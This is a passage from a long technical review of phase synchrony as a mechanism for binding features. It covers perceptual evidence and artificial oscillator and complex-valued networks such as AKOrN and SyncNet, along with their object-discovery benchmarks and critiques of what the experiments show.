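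Arnold objects that people sometimes bind colour and motion wrongly even when they have plenty of time to look. In one illusion, the red dots in the middle of a display drift one way and the green dots the other, while the dots at the edges do the reverse. Someone looking at the middle can see all the red dots move together, including those at the edges that are moving the opposite way. In another, a rotating pattern changes colour halfway through each turn, so neither colour is paired more often with one direction. People nevertheless see one colour as belonging mainly to one direction, because they match each colour with motion that occurred slightly earlier. These displays are still artificial, but the wrong pairings are hard to explain if colour and motion are joined from the start and stay joined.

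Arnold also disputes Scholte and de Haan's interpretation of the stroke study. Arnold says the study linked selective problems with motion to damage in the right lateral occipital cortex and at the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes, so the location of the damage did matter. Neither interpretation settles whether features need binding, because a stroke usually destroys a large piece of cortex, while the binding problem can arise between two neurons a fraction of a millimetre apart if one codes for colour, the other for motion, and both respond to more than one object.

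## Artificial networks built to group features by phase

Engineers can use phase to group features whether or not the cortex does. They give each unit of an artificial network a phase, choose how the phases affect one another, and check whether units that respond to the same object end up with the same phase. Most of these networks are built for object discovery, which means dividing an image into objects without labelled examples.

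### Units with a magnitude and a phase

An ordinary artificial unit outputs a single number, which indicates how strongly its feature is present. A complex-valued unit outputs a complex number instead:

$$z = m\,e^{i\varphi}$$

Each feature can be pictured as an arrow. Its length, the magnitude *m*, indicates how strongly the feature is present, and its direction, the phase φ, indicates which group the feature belongs to. The magnitude stands in for a neuron's firing rate and the phase for the timing of its spikes. The network computes the phase as a second number, so nothing has to oscillate.

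A unit adds its inputs by laying the arrows end to end. Suppose it receives two inputs of magnitude 1, each with a weight of 1. If they are in phase, their sum has a magnitude of 2. If they have opposite phases, they cancel and the sum is 0. If they are 90° apart, the sum has a magnitude of 1.41 and a phase halfway between them. The unit therefore responds most strongly to inputs that share a phase, a little like a coincidence detector.

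If the two features belong to different objects, a unit that is processing one of them should ignore the other, but cancelling removes its response to both. Plain addition also does not distinguish a difference in phase from inhibition, as Muzellec, Alamia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics*. An in-phase input with a weight of −1 would produce the same 0.

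Löwe, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery*, dealt with both problems by adopting a gating term from earlier work by David Reichert and Thomas Serre. It averages the magnitude of the sum with the result that the unit would get if it ignored phase altogether. Leaving out a learned constant, the output magnitude is

$$m_{\text{out}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\sum_j w_j z_j\right| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j |z_j|$$

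where *w* stands for the weights. For a first input of magnitude 1 and weight 1, this changes the outputs as follows:

| Second input (magnitude 1) | Plain sum | With gating |
|---|---|---|
| In phase, weight 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90° apart, weight 1 | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| Opposite phase, weight 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In phase, weight −1 | 0 | 0 |

With gating, adding an opposite-phase input leaves the magnitude at 1, the same as if that input were absent. This also holds when the second input is weaker. For an opposing input of 0.4, the two halves of the formula are 0.3 and 0.7, which add up to 1, and the output keeps the phase of the stronger input. When the inputs are exactly equal, as in the table, the arrows cancel and the output has no definite phase. The unit therefore responds to the dominant group, and inputs fully out of phase with that group don't change its output.

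### From settling to a single pass

In the early 1990s, Michael Mozer, Richard Zemel and colleagues trained networks to give different objects different phases, but they had to supply the correct grouping during training. Reichert and Serre removed that requirement in 2014. They trained a deep Boltzmann machine, an ordinary network without phases that learns which patterns of activity are likely. When testing it, they gave each unit a random starting phase and let the units settle into groups.

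This showed that grouping could emerge in a network that had received no information about objects. But the method was slow, since the phases needed hundreds or thousands of steps to settle, and it handled only images made of pure black and white. Löwe and colleagues also found it unreliable, because their version of the machine could reconstruct images reasonably well and still fail to give each object its own phase.

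Löwe and colleagues therefore used phases during training as well. Their network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. The brightness of each pixel sets the magnitude of an input, and every input starts with a phase of zero. Each layer can shift phases by a learned amount. Training rewards only output magnitudes that match the original brightness, so the network receives no object labels and no targets for the phases. It learns to separate the phases because this helps it reconstruct the image, and its reconstructions were more accurate than those of a matching autoencoder without phases. After training, the network can separate the phases in a single pass.

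To obtain object masks, the researchers grouped the output phases with *k*-means, a standard clustering method, after telling it how many objects the image contained. They scored the masks with the adjusted Rand index (ARI). This looks at every pair of pixels and asks whether the predicted and the correct division of the image treat the pair the same way, putting both pixels in one group or in different groups. If *A* is the share of pairs on which the divisions agree, then

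$$\text{ARI} = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

If a model's grouping and the correct grouping agree on 90% of pixel pairs, and chance would produce 50%, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Researchers often multiply it by 100, so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The foreground version, FG-ARI, counts only pixels that belong to objects.

The usual competitors to phase-based networks are slot-based models, which have several vectors, called slots, that compete to account for parts of the image. These are different from the time slots within a gamma cycle. After training, each slot ideally describes one object. Features stored in the same slot are grouped together, so the model doesn't need phase to group them. Slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, assigns parts of the image to slots over several rounds.

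On tiny greyscale images of two or three simple shapes, the complex autoencoder and slot attention both scored 99 or more on FG-ARI. On images that combined a handwritten digit with a shape, the autoencoder scored 97 and slot attention 9. The Boltzmann machine scored 74 on two shapes, 42 on three shapes and 18 on a digit with a shape. These scores probably understate how well it can work. They come from a reimplementation, because Reichert and Serre had published neither code nor scores, and its results looked worse than the pictures in their paper.

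The autoencoder needed gating to separate objects. Without it, the score on images with two shapes fell from 100 to 7, since nothing then led the network to separate the phases. The score also fell, to 67, when images contained four shapes. It was still 97 when each image contained two shapes drawn from five kinds, so the drop came from the number of objects in an image rather than their variety. A network trained on images with two shapes scored only 76 on images with three.

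Colour was another obstacle, mainly because of how the researchers scored the masks. A colour image has three outputs per pixel, for red, green and blue, each with its own phase. The scoring has to ignore the phase of any output close to zero, because that phase is meaningless. The scoring would then separate a pure red object from a pure blue one because different outputs remained for each, even if the network had not separated their phases at all.

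### More dimensions, more training signals

Later networks tried to handle colour images and more objects. *Contrastive Training of Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (Aleksandar Stanić and colleagues, 2023) added a training signal that rewards similar phases in some units and different phases in others. According to Muzellec and colleagues, this extended the method to colour images with more objects. Anand Gopalakrishnan and colleagues improved the grouping in 2024 by processing the image repeatedly and using complex weights, which can shift phases as well as scale magnitudes.

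In 2023, Löwe and colleagues introduced Rotating Features, which replaces the two-dimensional arrow with a vector in more dimensions. The vector's length still indicates whether a feature is present, and its direction indicates the group. Extra dimensions leave more room for separate groups. At most four arrows can all be at least 90° apart in a plane, compared with eight in four dimensions.

Miyato and colleagues collected FG-ARI scores for these models on three sets of artificial images. Each Tetrominoes image contains up to three block shapes, each dSprites image up to six flat shapes, and each CLEVR image up to six simple solids in a rendered three-dimensional scene.

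| Model | Tetrominoes | dSprites | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex autoencoder (2022) | 78 | 51 | 27 |
| Contrastive training (2023) | 84 | 56 | 54 |
| Rotating Features (2023) | 42 | 88.8 | 66.4 |
| Recurrence and complex weights (2024) | 89 | 82 | 59 |
| Slot attention (2020) | 99.5 | 91.3 | 98.8 |

The newer networks do much better than the complex autoencoder on the two harder sets, but none comes close to slot attention on CLEVR.

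Rotating Features also produced masks for photographs when it received features from DINO, a large image model trained without labels, instead of the photographs themselves. On Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs, its masks scored 40.7 on a measure of overlap with the true objects. Miyato and colleagues got 44.3 by clustering DINO's features directly. The two evaluations may have differed in other ways, but the comparison gives no evidence that adding phases improved on what DINO already provided.

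### Kuramoto oscillators as units

Miyato and colleagues built the Kuramoto model into a network called AKOrN (artificial Kuramoto oscillatory neurons). Each oscillator is a vector **x** of length 1, so only its direction can change. The researchers used four dimensions in the main object-discovery and Sudoku experiments. A two-dimensional version is closest to the original Kuramoto model, which describes each oscillator by a single angle, but it scored 45 on one difficult set of images, compared with 81 for four dimensions, because it could not fit the training data well.

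The oscillators follow the equation

$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}_i}{dt} = \mathbf{\Omega}_i\mathbf{x}_i + \text{Proj}_{\mathbf{x}_i}\Big(\mathbf{c}_i + \sum_j \mathbf{J}_{ij}\mathbf{x}_j\Big)$$

The matrix **Ω** makes an oscillator rotate by itself, like the natural frequency in the original model. The stimulus term **c** comes from the image or from the previous layer. It acts like another oscillator that pulls on this one but never moves in response. The network learns the matrices **J**, which set how the oscillators act on one another.

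The projection step removes any part of the pull that points along the oscillator itself, since that part could only change its length:

$$\text{Proj}_{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{y}) = \mathbf{y} - \langle\mathbf{y},\mathbf{x}\rangle\,\mathbf{x}$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which measures how far **y** extends in the direction of **x**. Suppose an oscillator points along (1, 0) and the total pull on it is (1, 1), which is 45° away. The dot product is 1, so the projection leaves (0, 1), a purely sideways push. A step of 0.5 in that direction gives (1, 0.5). The network then scales the vector back to length 1. The oscillator now points 27° from where it started, a little over halfway towards the pull.

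In the more successful versions of AKOrN, the couplings come from self-attention, which transformers use to pass information between parts of an input. How strongly two image patches affect each other then depends on the current directions of their oscillators, and the network recalculates this at every step. Shadlen and Movshon objected that something must work out the grouping before synchrony can signal it. AKOrN does both together, using rules it learns in training. A partial grouping changes the couplings, which in turn change the grouping.

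An energy function measures how far the oscillators are from satisfying their couplings and stimuli:

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbf{x}_i^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{J}_{ij}\mathbf{x}_j - \sum_i \mathbf{c}_i^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{x}_i$$

With no stimulus and a coupling of 1 in each direction, two oscillators have an energy of −1 when aligned, 0 when at right angles and +1 when opposed. Miyato and colleagues proved that the energy never rises if the couplings are symmetric and the rotation terms meet certain conditions. The networks they used did not meet these conditions, because asymmetric couplings worked better, but the energy still tended to fall.

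After a fixed number of steps, a readout turns the oscillators into ordinary features. It takes weighted sums of the vectors and keeps only the length of each sum:

$$m_k = \Big\|\sum_i \mathbf{U}_{ki}\mathbf{x}_i\Big\|$$

Two aligned oscillators with equal weights give a length of 2, and two opposed ones give 0, as with the complex units. The readout can therefore detect the oscillators' relative directions without depending on their overall direction. Its output becomes the stimulus for the next layer.

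The researchers trained the network to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image, such as different crops, and different outputs for different images. They then clustered the features from the final readout to get masks. The clustering method starts with each patch as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are closest on average, until it reaches a preset number of clusters. The masks therefore come from features computed from the oscillators, and patches in the same mask may contain oscillators that point in different directions.

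### AKOrN's scores on object discovery

Miyato and colleagues also used a second score alongside FG-ARI, the mean best overlap (MBO). They matched each cluster with the true object mask it overlapped most, divided the shared area by the total area the two covered, and averaged the results. If a predicted mask covers all 100 pixels of an object plus 100 pixels of background, the overlap is 100 / 200, or 50%. FG-ARI doesn't penalize this mistake because it excludes background pixels.

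The main artificial test was CLEVRTex, a set of images with up to ten textured objects on textured backgrounds. For comparison, the researchers trained a network without oscillators that repeated its self-attention layers in the same way and had about as many parameters.

| Model | FG-ARI | MBO |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, no repetition | 46.4 | 25.1 |
| Repeated self-attention | 76.3 | 48.5 |
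| AKOrN | 80.5 | 54.9 |
| AKOrN with finer masks | 87.7 | 55.3 |
| Larger AKOrN with finer masks | 88.5 | 59.7 |
| Slot attention | 62.4 | – |
| SlotDiffusion, improved version | 78.5 | 68.7 |
| Invariant slot attention | 92.9 | – |

The oscillators raised FG-ARI by 4.2 points and MBO by 6.4. AKOrN also did better than its counterpart on the simpler image sets, scoring 91 against 82.5 on CLEVR, for example. These gains are modest, and repeating the layers seems to have helped much more, since the vision transformer scored 30 points below the network with repeated layers.

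Comparing the best AKOrN result, 88.5, with the matched network's 76.3 would be misleading because the best result came from a larger model that the researchers trained for twice as long. They also ran it on slightly shifted copies of each image and interleaved the outputs to get a finer grid of features. For the standard model, this step alone added 7 points, more than the oscillators did.

AKOrN is competitive with slot-based models but not ahead of them. It easily beat the original slot attention and came within about four points of invariant slot attention, the best slot-based model trained from scratch. It scored 87.7 to that model's 84.4 on objects with unfamiliar shapes and materials, but 77.0 to 86.2 when objects and background had similar textures. AKOrN compares less well on MBO. Its masks fitted the objects less tightly than those of the improved SlotDiffusion, and on CLEVR its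 MBO was 45, against 61 for Rotating Features, which had a much lower FG-ARI. This suggests that AKOrN is better at telling objects apart than at finding their edges.

The researchers trained AKOrN without labels on the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, then tested it on two other photo collections. On Pascal VOC it scored an MBO of 52.0, compared with 47.2 for DINO with the same finer masks and 50.4 for the best slot-based model in the comparison, which used DINO's features. On COCO, whose scenes are more crowded, AKOrN scored 31.3, above DINO's 29.4 but below the best slot-based model's 35.0.

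These are good results for a network that learned from photographs without using DINO. They do not show how much the oscillators contributed, because the researchers did not report results on these photographs for a matched network without oscillators, and DINO differs from AKOrN in its training method as well as its units. The scores are also low in absolute terms, since an MBO of 31 means that the masks and objects shared, on average, less than a third of their combined area.

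AKOrN scored higher on both collections, 60.3 on Pascal VOC and 40.3 on COCO, when the researchers counted all objects of one category as a single region. A mask that covers two neighbouring dogs scores well on this measure but badly when each dog counts separately. Part of the difference may come from the fixed number of clusters (four for every Pascal VOC image and seven for every COCO image), which leaves too few masks for a crowded scene.

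### Sudoku with extra steps and repeated runs

Miyato and colleagues also trained AKOrN on Sudoku puzzles that started with 31 to 42 digits filled in. It solved nearly all new puzzles of this kind. They then tested it on harder puzzles, with only 17 to 34 digits filled in.

With the 16 steps used in training, AKOrN solved 17% of the hard puzzles and the matched network solved 14%, so the oscillators made little difference. With more steps, AKOrN reached 52% at 128 steps, while the matched network reached 34% at 32 steps but got worse on the easier puzzles.

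Reaching the headline figure of 89.5% required running the network many times on each puzzle and keeping the answer from the run with the lowest energy. Different runs can produce different answers because the oscillators for blank squares start in random directions. With 100 runs of 128 steps, choosing the lowest-energy answer raised accuracy to 74%, or to 82% when the researchers added up the energy over all the steps in a run. Taking the most common answer did not help, so the energy carried information about which answers were correct.

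The paper describes the final setting both as 1,000 runs of 512 steps and as 4,096 runs of 128 steps, either of which is more than half a million steps per puzzle. The matched network was not given many attempts to choose from, so the fair comparison is 52% with 34%, and even that allows AKOrN four times as many steps. Choosing by energy is also less useful for Sudoku, where anyone can check a finished grid against the rules, than it might be for problems whose answers are hard to check.

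The puzzles show that oscillators can search for a state that satisfies many constraints at once. They don't test binding in the sense of linking the features of an object.

### Networks from 2025 and 2026

Muzellec and colleagues used Kuramoto dynamics to help a network recognise several handwritten digits in one small image. The phases in its first layer start at random values and evolve for 15 steps, as nearby units pull each other's phases together or push them apart according to a learned pattern. Later layers process the result with complex-valued units and the same gating term as the complex autoencoder. In one version, these layers also send signals back to adjust the phases.

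Unlike AKOrN, this network learns its grouping from the correct masks. Training penalises phase differences within a digit and favours average phases that cancel out across digits when added as vectors. This works for two or three digits. With four, it has the same weakness as repulsion in the Kuramoto model, because the average phases also cancel when two digits share one phase and the other two share the opposite phase.

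The researchers trained on two or three digits and avoided this case. Their network was 10 to 15% more accurate than an ordinary one of the same size when the digits overlapped or the image was noisy. After training on two digits, it could also give a third digit its own phase, about a third of a cycle from the others. It remained more accurate with up to eight digits, although accuracy fell steeply for every network. It was also more accurate when the researchers placed the digits on small greyscale photographs, but it separated the phases much less cleanly. The objects were still digits, so this did not test the network on natural scenes.

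Dan and Wu (2026) went back to using spiking neurons in *From Cortical Synchronous Rhythm to Brain Inspired Learning Mechanism*. Each pixel has a neuron and an oscillator that controls when the neuron can fire, and the neurons' recent spikes affect how the oscillators synchronise. They tested grouping on two artificial scenes, one with two separate squares and the other with a square inside a ring. The neurons for each object fired together, alternating with those for the other object.

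This is a weak test because the two objects in each scene differed in brightness, 1.0 versus 0.5, and the researchers made the network push apart pixels that differed in brightness. In the squares scene, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, so a simple cutoff at 0.75 would separate the objects almost perfectly. In the ring scene, where the noise was 0.2, the same cutoff would misplace about 11% of the pixels. The network did more than a cutoff would there, but neither scene required it to separate objects that looked alike. Its other tests used brain scans, speech, heart recordings and digits presented pixel by pixel, and none involved finding objects in photographs.

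Dai and Song (2026), in *Winfree Oscillatory Neural Network*, did use photographs, but to classify them. Their network follows an older model of oscillators by Arthur Winfree:

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \omega_i + S(\theta_i)\sum_j c_{ij}\,I(\theta_j)$$

Here *I* is the influence an oscillator exerts at its current phase, *S* is an oscillator's sensitivity to influence at its own phase, and *c* is the coupling strength. In one version *I* is the sine and *S* is the cosine, and in another the network learns both.

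On ImageNet, a version with 12 million parameters classified 76.8% of images correctly, about as many as ResNet-50, a standard image network with twice as many parameters, which scored 76.9%. AKOrN scored 67.5%, but with only 5 million parameters. On a smaller set of 100 ImageNet categories, Dai and Song's version with 3 million parameters beat AKOrN by one to two percentage points. The network also found the best route through 76% of difficult mazes, or 80% when the researchers ran it 32 times and kept the answer with the lowest energy, compared with 36% for AKOrN.

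These results show that an oscillator network can handle a large set of photographs, but not that it binds features into objects. After training, the network's phases formed two clusters half a cycle apart. One corresponded to broad regions of the image and the other to edges and fine detail. Both covered the same object, so the phases separated coarse information from fine information rather than one object from another.

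The equation itself pushes phases towards the two clusters, at least in the version with a sine and a cosine, although Dai and Song treat the clusters as something the network found on its own. Suppose two oscillators both have a phase of 45° and a positive coupling. In the Kuramoto model they would not affect each other, because their phases match. In this equation each still receives a push of cos 45° × sin 45° = 0.5, and the push stops only when they reach 90°. Two oscillators at −45° move to −90° in the same way, so phases tend to collect at two fixed points half a cycle apart.

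This also means that a phase can have a meaning regardless of the other phases. Löwe and colleagues had designed their autoencoder to prevent this. If all the input phases shift by the same amount, its output phases shift equally and nothing else changes, so only the differences between phases can carry information. Without that property, a network could use a particular phase to label a feature, such as an edge, and the phase would no longer be free to indicate which features belong together.

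### What an object mask shows

Among these networks, only Rotating Features and AKOrN have object-mask scores on photographs. A good mask shows that a network's features distinguish the regions of one object from those of another. This form of grouping can be difficult when an object has several colours or a broken outline.

But the scores don't measure whether a network matches each colour to the right shape. Location already links many of the features at one spot, as it does in early visual areas. The masks also link different spots, but they provide no evidence about features that a later layer represents independently of position.

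Löwe and colleagues sorted the features in the complex autoencoder's compressed code by phase, set all but one group to zero, and gave the decoder some extra training to draw a single object from the remaining group. The decoder drew the individual shapes accurately. The phases therefore separated the information needed to reconstruct each object, which is closer to binding than a mask is, though only for simple shapes.

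Even there, the network usually gave the same kind of shape the same phase, so the phase partly coded for shape rather than serving purely as a temporary tag. It cannot have coded only for shape, since the network still scored 95 on images with two identical triangles. Muzellec and colleagues' network did not tie phases to particular digits, so a 9 could have one phase in one image and another in the next.

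AKOrN makes it harder to separate the grouping tag from the feature. All its vectors have the same length, so their directions must encode everything, including which features are present and which belong together. Miyato and colleagues acknowledge that a single oscillator cannot represent whether a feature is present. If two oscillators point the same way, that alone doesn't show whether they belong to the same object or represent similar features.

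Nor does a mask contain any information about relations, such as whether the dog or the man in a photograph did the biting.

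## Tests of whether synchrony itself improves a network

An oscillator network can outperform an ordinary one for reasons unrelated to synchrony. Its units update one another many times before the network produces an answer, so it does more computation per image. Rescaling every oscillator to the same length keeps activity stable over those steps, and units that push each other apart compete, much as slots do in slot attention. An ordinary network can have all of these properties. In AKOrN, repeating the self-attention layers seems to have helped object discovery far more than the oscillators did.

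Researchers can isolate the effect of synchrony by training a second network that replaces the phases with another mechanism but is otherwise the same. They can also disturb the phases of a trained network. Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, did both with SyncNet, a network in which phase controls how the parts communicate.

### Messages weighted by phase

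SyncNet answers questions about simple images. It turns the image into a grid of features. Each cell of the grid has 16 oscillators like AKOrN's, which interact with those in neighbouring cells for eight steps. Six modules then compete for the cells. A module gets a larger share of a cell if its phases are similar to the cell's, and its share also depends on a learned bias toward certain positions in the image.

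Each module has a content state, which summarises its part of the image, and a phase, which is a vector of length 1 in six dimensions. Each module updates its content with its own small network, so different modules can learn different functions. Over eight steps, the modules exchange messages, update their contents and adjust their phases. Two modules pull their phases together or push them apart depending partly on their contents.

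A seventh module, the head, receives the question and produces the answer. It has no direct access to the image, so it depends on messages from the others. Module *k* receives

$$\mathbf{r}_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j \neq k} \mathbf{m}_j\,\langle \mathbf{z}_j, \mathbf{z}_k\rangle$$

where **m** is a message, **z** is a phase and *M* is the number of other modules. The dot product in angle brackets is 1 for identical phases, 0 for phases at right angles and −1 for opposite phases.

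Suppose a module with phase (1, 0) receives messages from three others, and each message is a single number. The first sender has the same phase and sends 6, which contributes 6. The second has a perpendicular phase, (0, 1), and sends 9, which contributes 0. The third has the opposite phase, (−1, 0), and sends 3, which contributes −3. The module receives the average, (6 + 0 − 3) / 3 = 1. If the third sender's phase changed to (0, 1), the module would receive 2.

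In SyncNet, an opposite phase reverses a message instead of blocking it, whereas in communication through coherence, badly timed spikes have little effect. Two SyncNet modules have no effect on each other only if their phases are at right angles. A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* directions at right angles to one another, which limits how many groups of modules can communicate separately, much as the length of a gamma cycle limits the number of time slots.

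Willems and colleagues tested this limit by varying the number of dimensions. On Sort-of-CLEVR, a set of questions about scenes with six simple shapes, accuracy rose from 73.5% with two dimensions to 90% with three, then levelled off at 91 to 92%. Accuracy improved most on questions that involved three objects. On their other task, SQOOP, two dimensions worked best, and they could not explain why.

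### Results on unseen pairs

SQOOP tests whether a network can apply what it has learned to new combinations. Each question names two of 36 letters and digits and one of four spatial relations, and asks whether the relation holds in the image. In the hardest version, the training questions pair each first-named character with only one other character. Training then covers 36 of the 1,260 possible ordered pairs (36 × 35), or about 3%, and the test uses pairs the network has not seen. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

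SyncNet answered 72.9% of these questions correctly, 5.1 percentage points more than the next best of six comparison models. With two partners per object, it scored 81.1%, a lead of 3.9 points, and with four it scored 96.3%, a lead of 5.9 points. With eight or more partners, several models did about equally well. SyncNet was not better at relational reasoning in general. Three comparison models beat it on Sort-of-CLEVR, and on the three-object questions it scored 78.9%, compared with 87.6% for the best model.

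SyncNet's lead on SQOOP depended heavily on the number of communication steps. With two steps instead of eight, its accuracy on the hardest version fell to 57.8%, ten points below the best comparison model. The extra steps raised accuracy by about three times the size of SyncNet's lead. Accuracy also varied with the number of phase dimensions, ranging from 68.5% to 72.9% with three or more. At 68.5%, SyncNet would have led by less than a point.

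### Addresses made from content

Willems and colleagues then changed one component at a time and retrained the network from scratch. In some versions, a module's address, which determines whose messages it receives, came from its content instead of its phase. Some also combined messages using a softmax, which, as in ordinary attention, turns the alignments into positive weights that add up to 1.

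| Version of SyncNet | SQOOP, hardest version (± standard deviation) | Sort-of-CLEVR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.9% ± 2.1 | 91.9% |
| Phase addresses, softmax | 69.3% ± 3.7 | 91.6% |
| Content addresses, original rule | 70.2% ± 1.5 | 90.7% |
| Content addresses, softmax | 72.5% ± 4.4 | 91.1% |
| Same update network for all modules | 67.0% ± 4.6 | 90.7% |
| No preference for positions | 50.0% ± 0.1 | 90.9% |

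The closest control uses content addresses and keeps the original rule for combining messages. Each module calculates a new address from its current content at every step, instead of keeping a phase that evolves. The version with content addresses and softmax also replaces the shared channel with direct attention between modules, so it changes two things.

Willems and colleagues judged the differences between the four communication methods to be within noise, and concluded that the benefit came from dividing the network into modules rather than from synchrony. This is reasonable, but five training runs per version are too few to rule out a modest benefit from synchrony. The closest control scored 2.7 points below the original, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the true advantage of synchrony could be anywhere from zero to about five points.

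The control also resembles SyncNet more than the word "content" suggests. Its addresses are still directions, and modules still weight messages by how well those directions align. SyncNet's phases respond to the modules' contents, so the two kinds of address may carry much the same information.

All these versions kept the oscillators in the grid, so comparing them does not show whether the oscillators helped divide up the image. The version without a preference for positions comes closer to testing this, because its modules had to claim cells by phase alone. On SQOOP it performed at chance in every run. Willems and colleagues attribute this to a training failure, since the learning signal faded early. Phases might be able to divide these images, but this network did not learn to do so without help from position.

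### Reliance and necessity

Willems and colleagues also changed the phases in the trained network without retraining it. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change to the trained network | SQOOP, hardest version | Sort-of-CLEVR |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the phases of the six image modules from evolving | −22.8 | −42.7 |
| Give every module the same phase | −24.2 | −41.9 |
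| Swap the modules' starting phases | −1.9 | −5.6 |
| Swap starting phases and contents together | −23.2 | −31.9 |

Stopping the phases from evolving in the trained SyncNet reduced its accuracy to chance on SQOOP. On Sort-of-CLEVR, its average accuracy fell to about what a model can achieve from the questions alone, although the size of the drop varied widely between runs. The trained network therefore relies on evolving phases, but networks trained from scratch without evolving phases between modules did about as well.

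These results are compatible because a network can rely on a mechanism that its task doesn't require. A fast typist will make constant mistakes if someone rearranges the keys on the keyboard. The mistakes are evidence that the typist relies on the old layout, but not that fast typing requires it, since someone who had learned on the new layout might be just as fast.

Researchers test whether a trained network relies on synchrony by interfering with that network. To test whether a task requires synchrony, they have to train networks without it, and a single success is enough to show that the task doesn't require it. If a task did require synchrony, every successful network would rely on it, but one network's reliance doesn't show that the task requires it. Synchrony can also be useful without being necessary, for instance if it lets a network learn from fewer examples.

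Most interventions on brains test what the brain already relies on. For example, silencing the late response in V1 shows that an adult mouse uses that response to find a figure on a textured background. Experimenters cannot raise the same mouse again without the response to see whether its brain would learn another way to do the task.

Swapping SyncNet's starting phases did little harm, as one would expect if only a phase's relation to other phases matters. Swapping contents as well did great harm, because each module then received a part of the image it had not learned to handle. The modules had specialised, although the experiment does not show what each one computed.

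### Attention based on locking

*Selective Synchronization Attention* (Hays, 2026) gives synchrony a different role, within self-attention. Self-attention operates on tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. It normally sets how much one token draws on another by comparing a "query" vector from the first with a "key" vector from the second. The paper replaces this comparison with the Kuramoto model's locking condition.

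Each token has a vector of natural frequencies. If Δ is the distance between two tokens' frequency vectors, the attention weight between them, before normalisation, is

$$S = J\sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{\Delta}{KrJ}\right)^2}, \qquad J = e^{-\alpha\Delta^2}$$

provided that Δ is no greater than *KrJ*. Otherwise it is zero. *K* is the overall coupling strength, α sets how quickly coupling weakens with distance, and *r* measures how closely the phases of all the tokens agree. With α = 1 and *Kr* = 1, a distance of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.60, while a distance of 0.7 is too great for locking and gives zero.

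The network calculates these weights in one step, so nothing oscillates. The phases affect the weights only through *r*, which is the same for every pair of tokens within an attention head. Two tokens with equal frequencies therefore get the full weight even if their phases are opposite. In effect, the method measures the similarity of two learned vectors and applies a cutoff, without using phase as a tag.

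Hays measured the speed and memory use of single untrained blocks. At the longest input tested, 4,096 tokens, an ordinary transformer block was 3.2 times as fast and used a quarter of the memory. Hays attributes the speed difference partly to the highly optimised code available for ordinary attention. The cutoff should save work by removing many pairs, but in the untrained blocks most pairs were close enough to lock. Hays did not train a model or measure task accuracy, so there is no evidence yet that this form of attention is useful or that locking would make it so.

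### Correlated histories

Darlow, Regan and colleagues at the company Sakana AI used synchrony as the representation itself in *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025). Their network runs for a fixed number of internal steps, called ticks, even when the input is a still image. Each unit has a small network of its own that processes the unit's recent inputs. The model then compares the histories of pairs of units. Leaving out a scaling factor and an optional decay that favours recent ticks, the synchronisation between units *i* and *j* is

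$$S_{ij} = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} z_i^{\tau} z_j^{\tau}$$

where *z* is a unit's activity at each tick. If two units both have the history 1, −1, 1, −1, the sum is 4. If one of them has the opposite history, it is −4. A unit with the history 1, 1, −1, −1 gives 0 with either of them. The model uses these sums to choose where to look in the image and to produce its answer.

The formula measures synchrony only in a loose sense, because it does not correct for chance. Two units that stay at 2 for all four ticks get a score of 16, although nothing about their timing links them. Counting coincident spikes in an experiment without allowing for firing rates would be the same mistake.

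Darlow and colleagues reported that their model reached 72.5% accuracy on ImageNet, with an ordinary image network extracting the features first. They presented this as a demonstration rather than a competitive score. In a second test, the model had to give the first 100 moves along a route through a maze. They reported that it did much better than feed-forward networks and LSTMs, a common type of network with memory. This comparison does not isolate the effect of synchronisation, because the new model also gave every unit its own network for processing that unit's history.

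In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) tested how the released ImageNet model uses its histories. Supplying the same states in a random order left the final accuracy at 72%, because the formula is a sum, which does not depend on the order of its terms, and this model had learned almost no decay. Freezing the units after the fourth tick while the sums continued to accumulate reduced accuracy from 73% to 28%. The model therefore relies on states that vary over time, but not on their order.

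Shuffling all the units' histories together doesn't separate coincidence from overall activity, because it preserves which units are active at the same tick. Freezing the units doesn't either, because it removes all later variation. A better test would shuffle each unit's history separately, which would keep its average activity but destroy the coincidences. Neuroscientists do something similar when they compare spikes from different showings of a stimulus.

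Much of the information was also present before any synchronisation. With 50 image categories, Hannagan could identify the correct one 75% of the time from the average of the initial image features, and about 87% of the time from the synchronisation values at their best. The later processing helped, but a fair test would compare the model with another network that has the same image features, number of ticks and pairwise products. The products matter because, by themselves, they let the model detect combinations that a weighted sum of single units would miss.

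### Oscillators that adjust connections

Fanaskov and Oseledets (2025), in *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons*, propose a theory that gives each unit both an ordinary activity and an oscillator. They stand for a neuron's firing rate and timing, like the magnitude and phase of a complex-valued unit. In the version they tested, the connection between units *i* and *j* has the strength

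$$W_{ij} + \kappa\,\langle\boldsymbol{\mu}_i, \boldsymbol{\mu}_j\rangle$$

where *W* is the ordinary weight, **μ** is an oscillator's direction and κ sets how much the oscillators matter. With a weight of 0.3 and κ = 0.2, the connection has a strength of 0.5 when the oscillators are aligned, 0.3 when they are at right angles and 0.1 when they are opposed. The influence also runs the other way, since units that are active together pull their oscillators into alignment.

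Fanaskov and Oseledets built the theory on a Hopfield network, in which units update one another until they settle into a stored pattern. They proved that the combined system has an energy that never rises, provided that the connections are symmetric and all the oscillators have the same natural rotation. The coupling contributes

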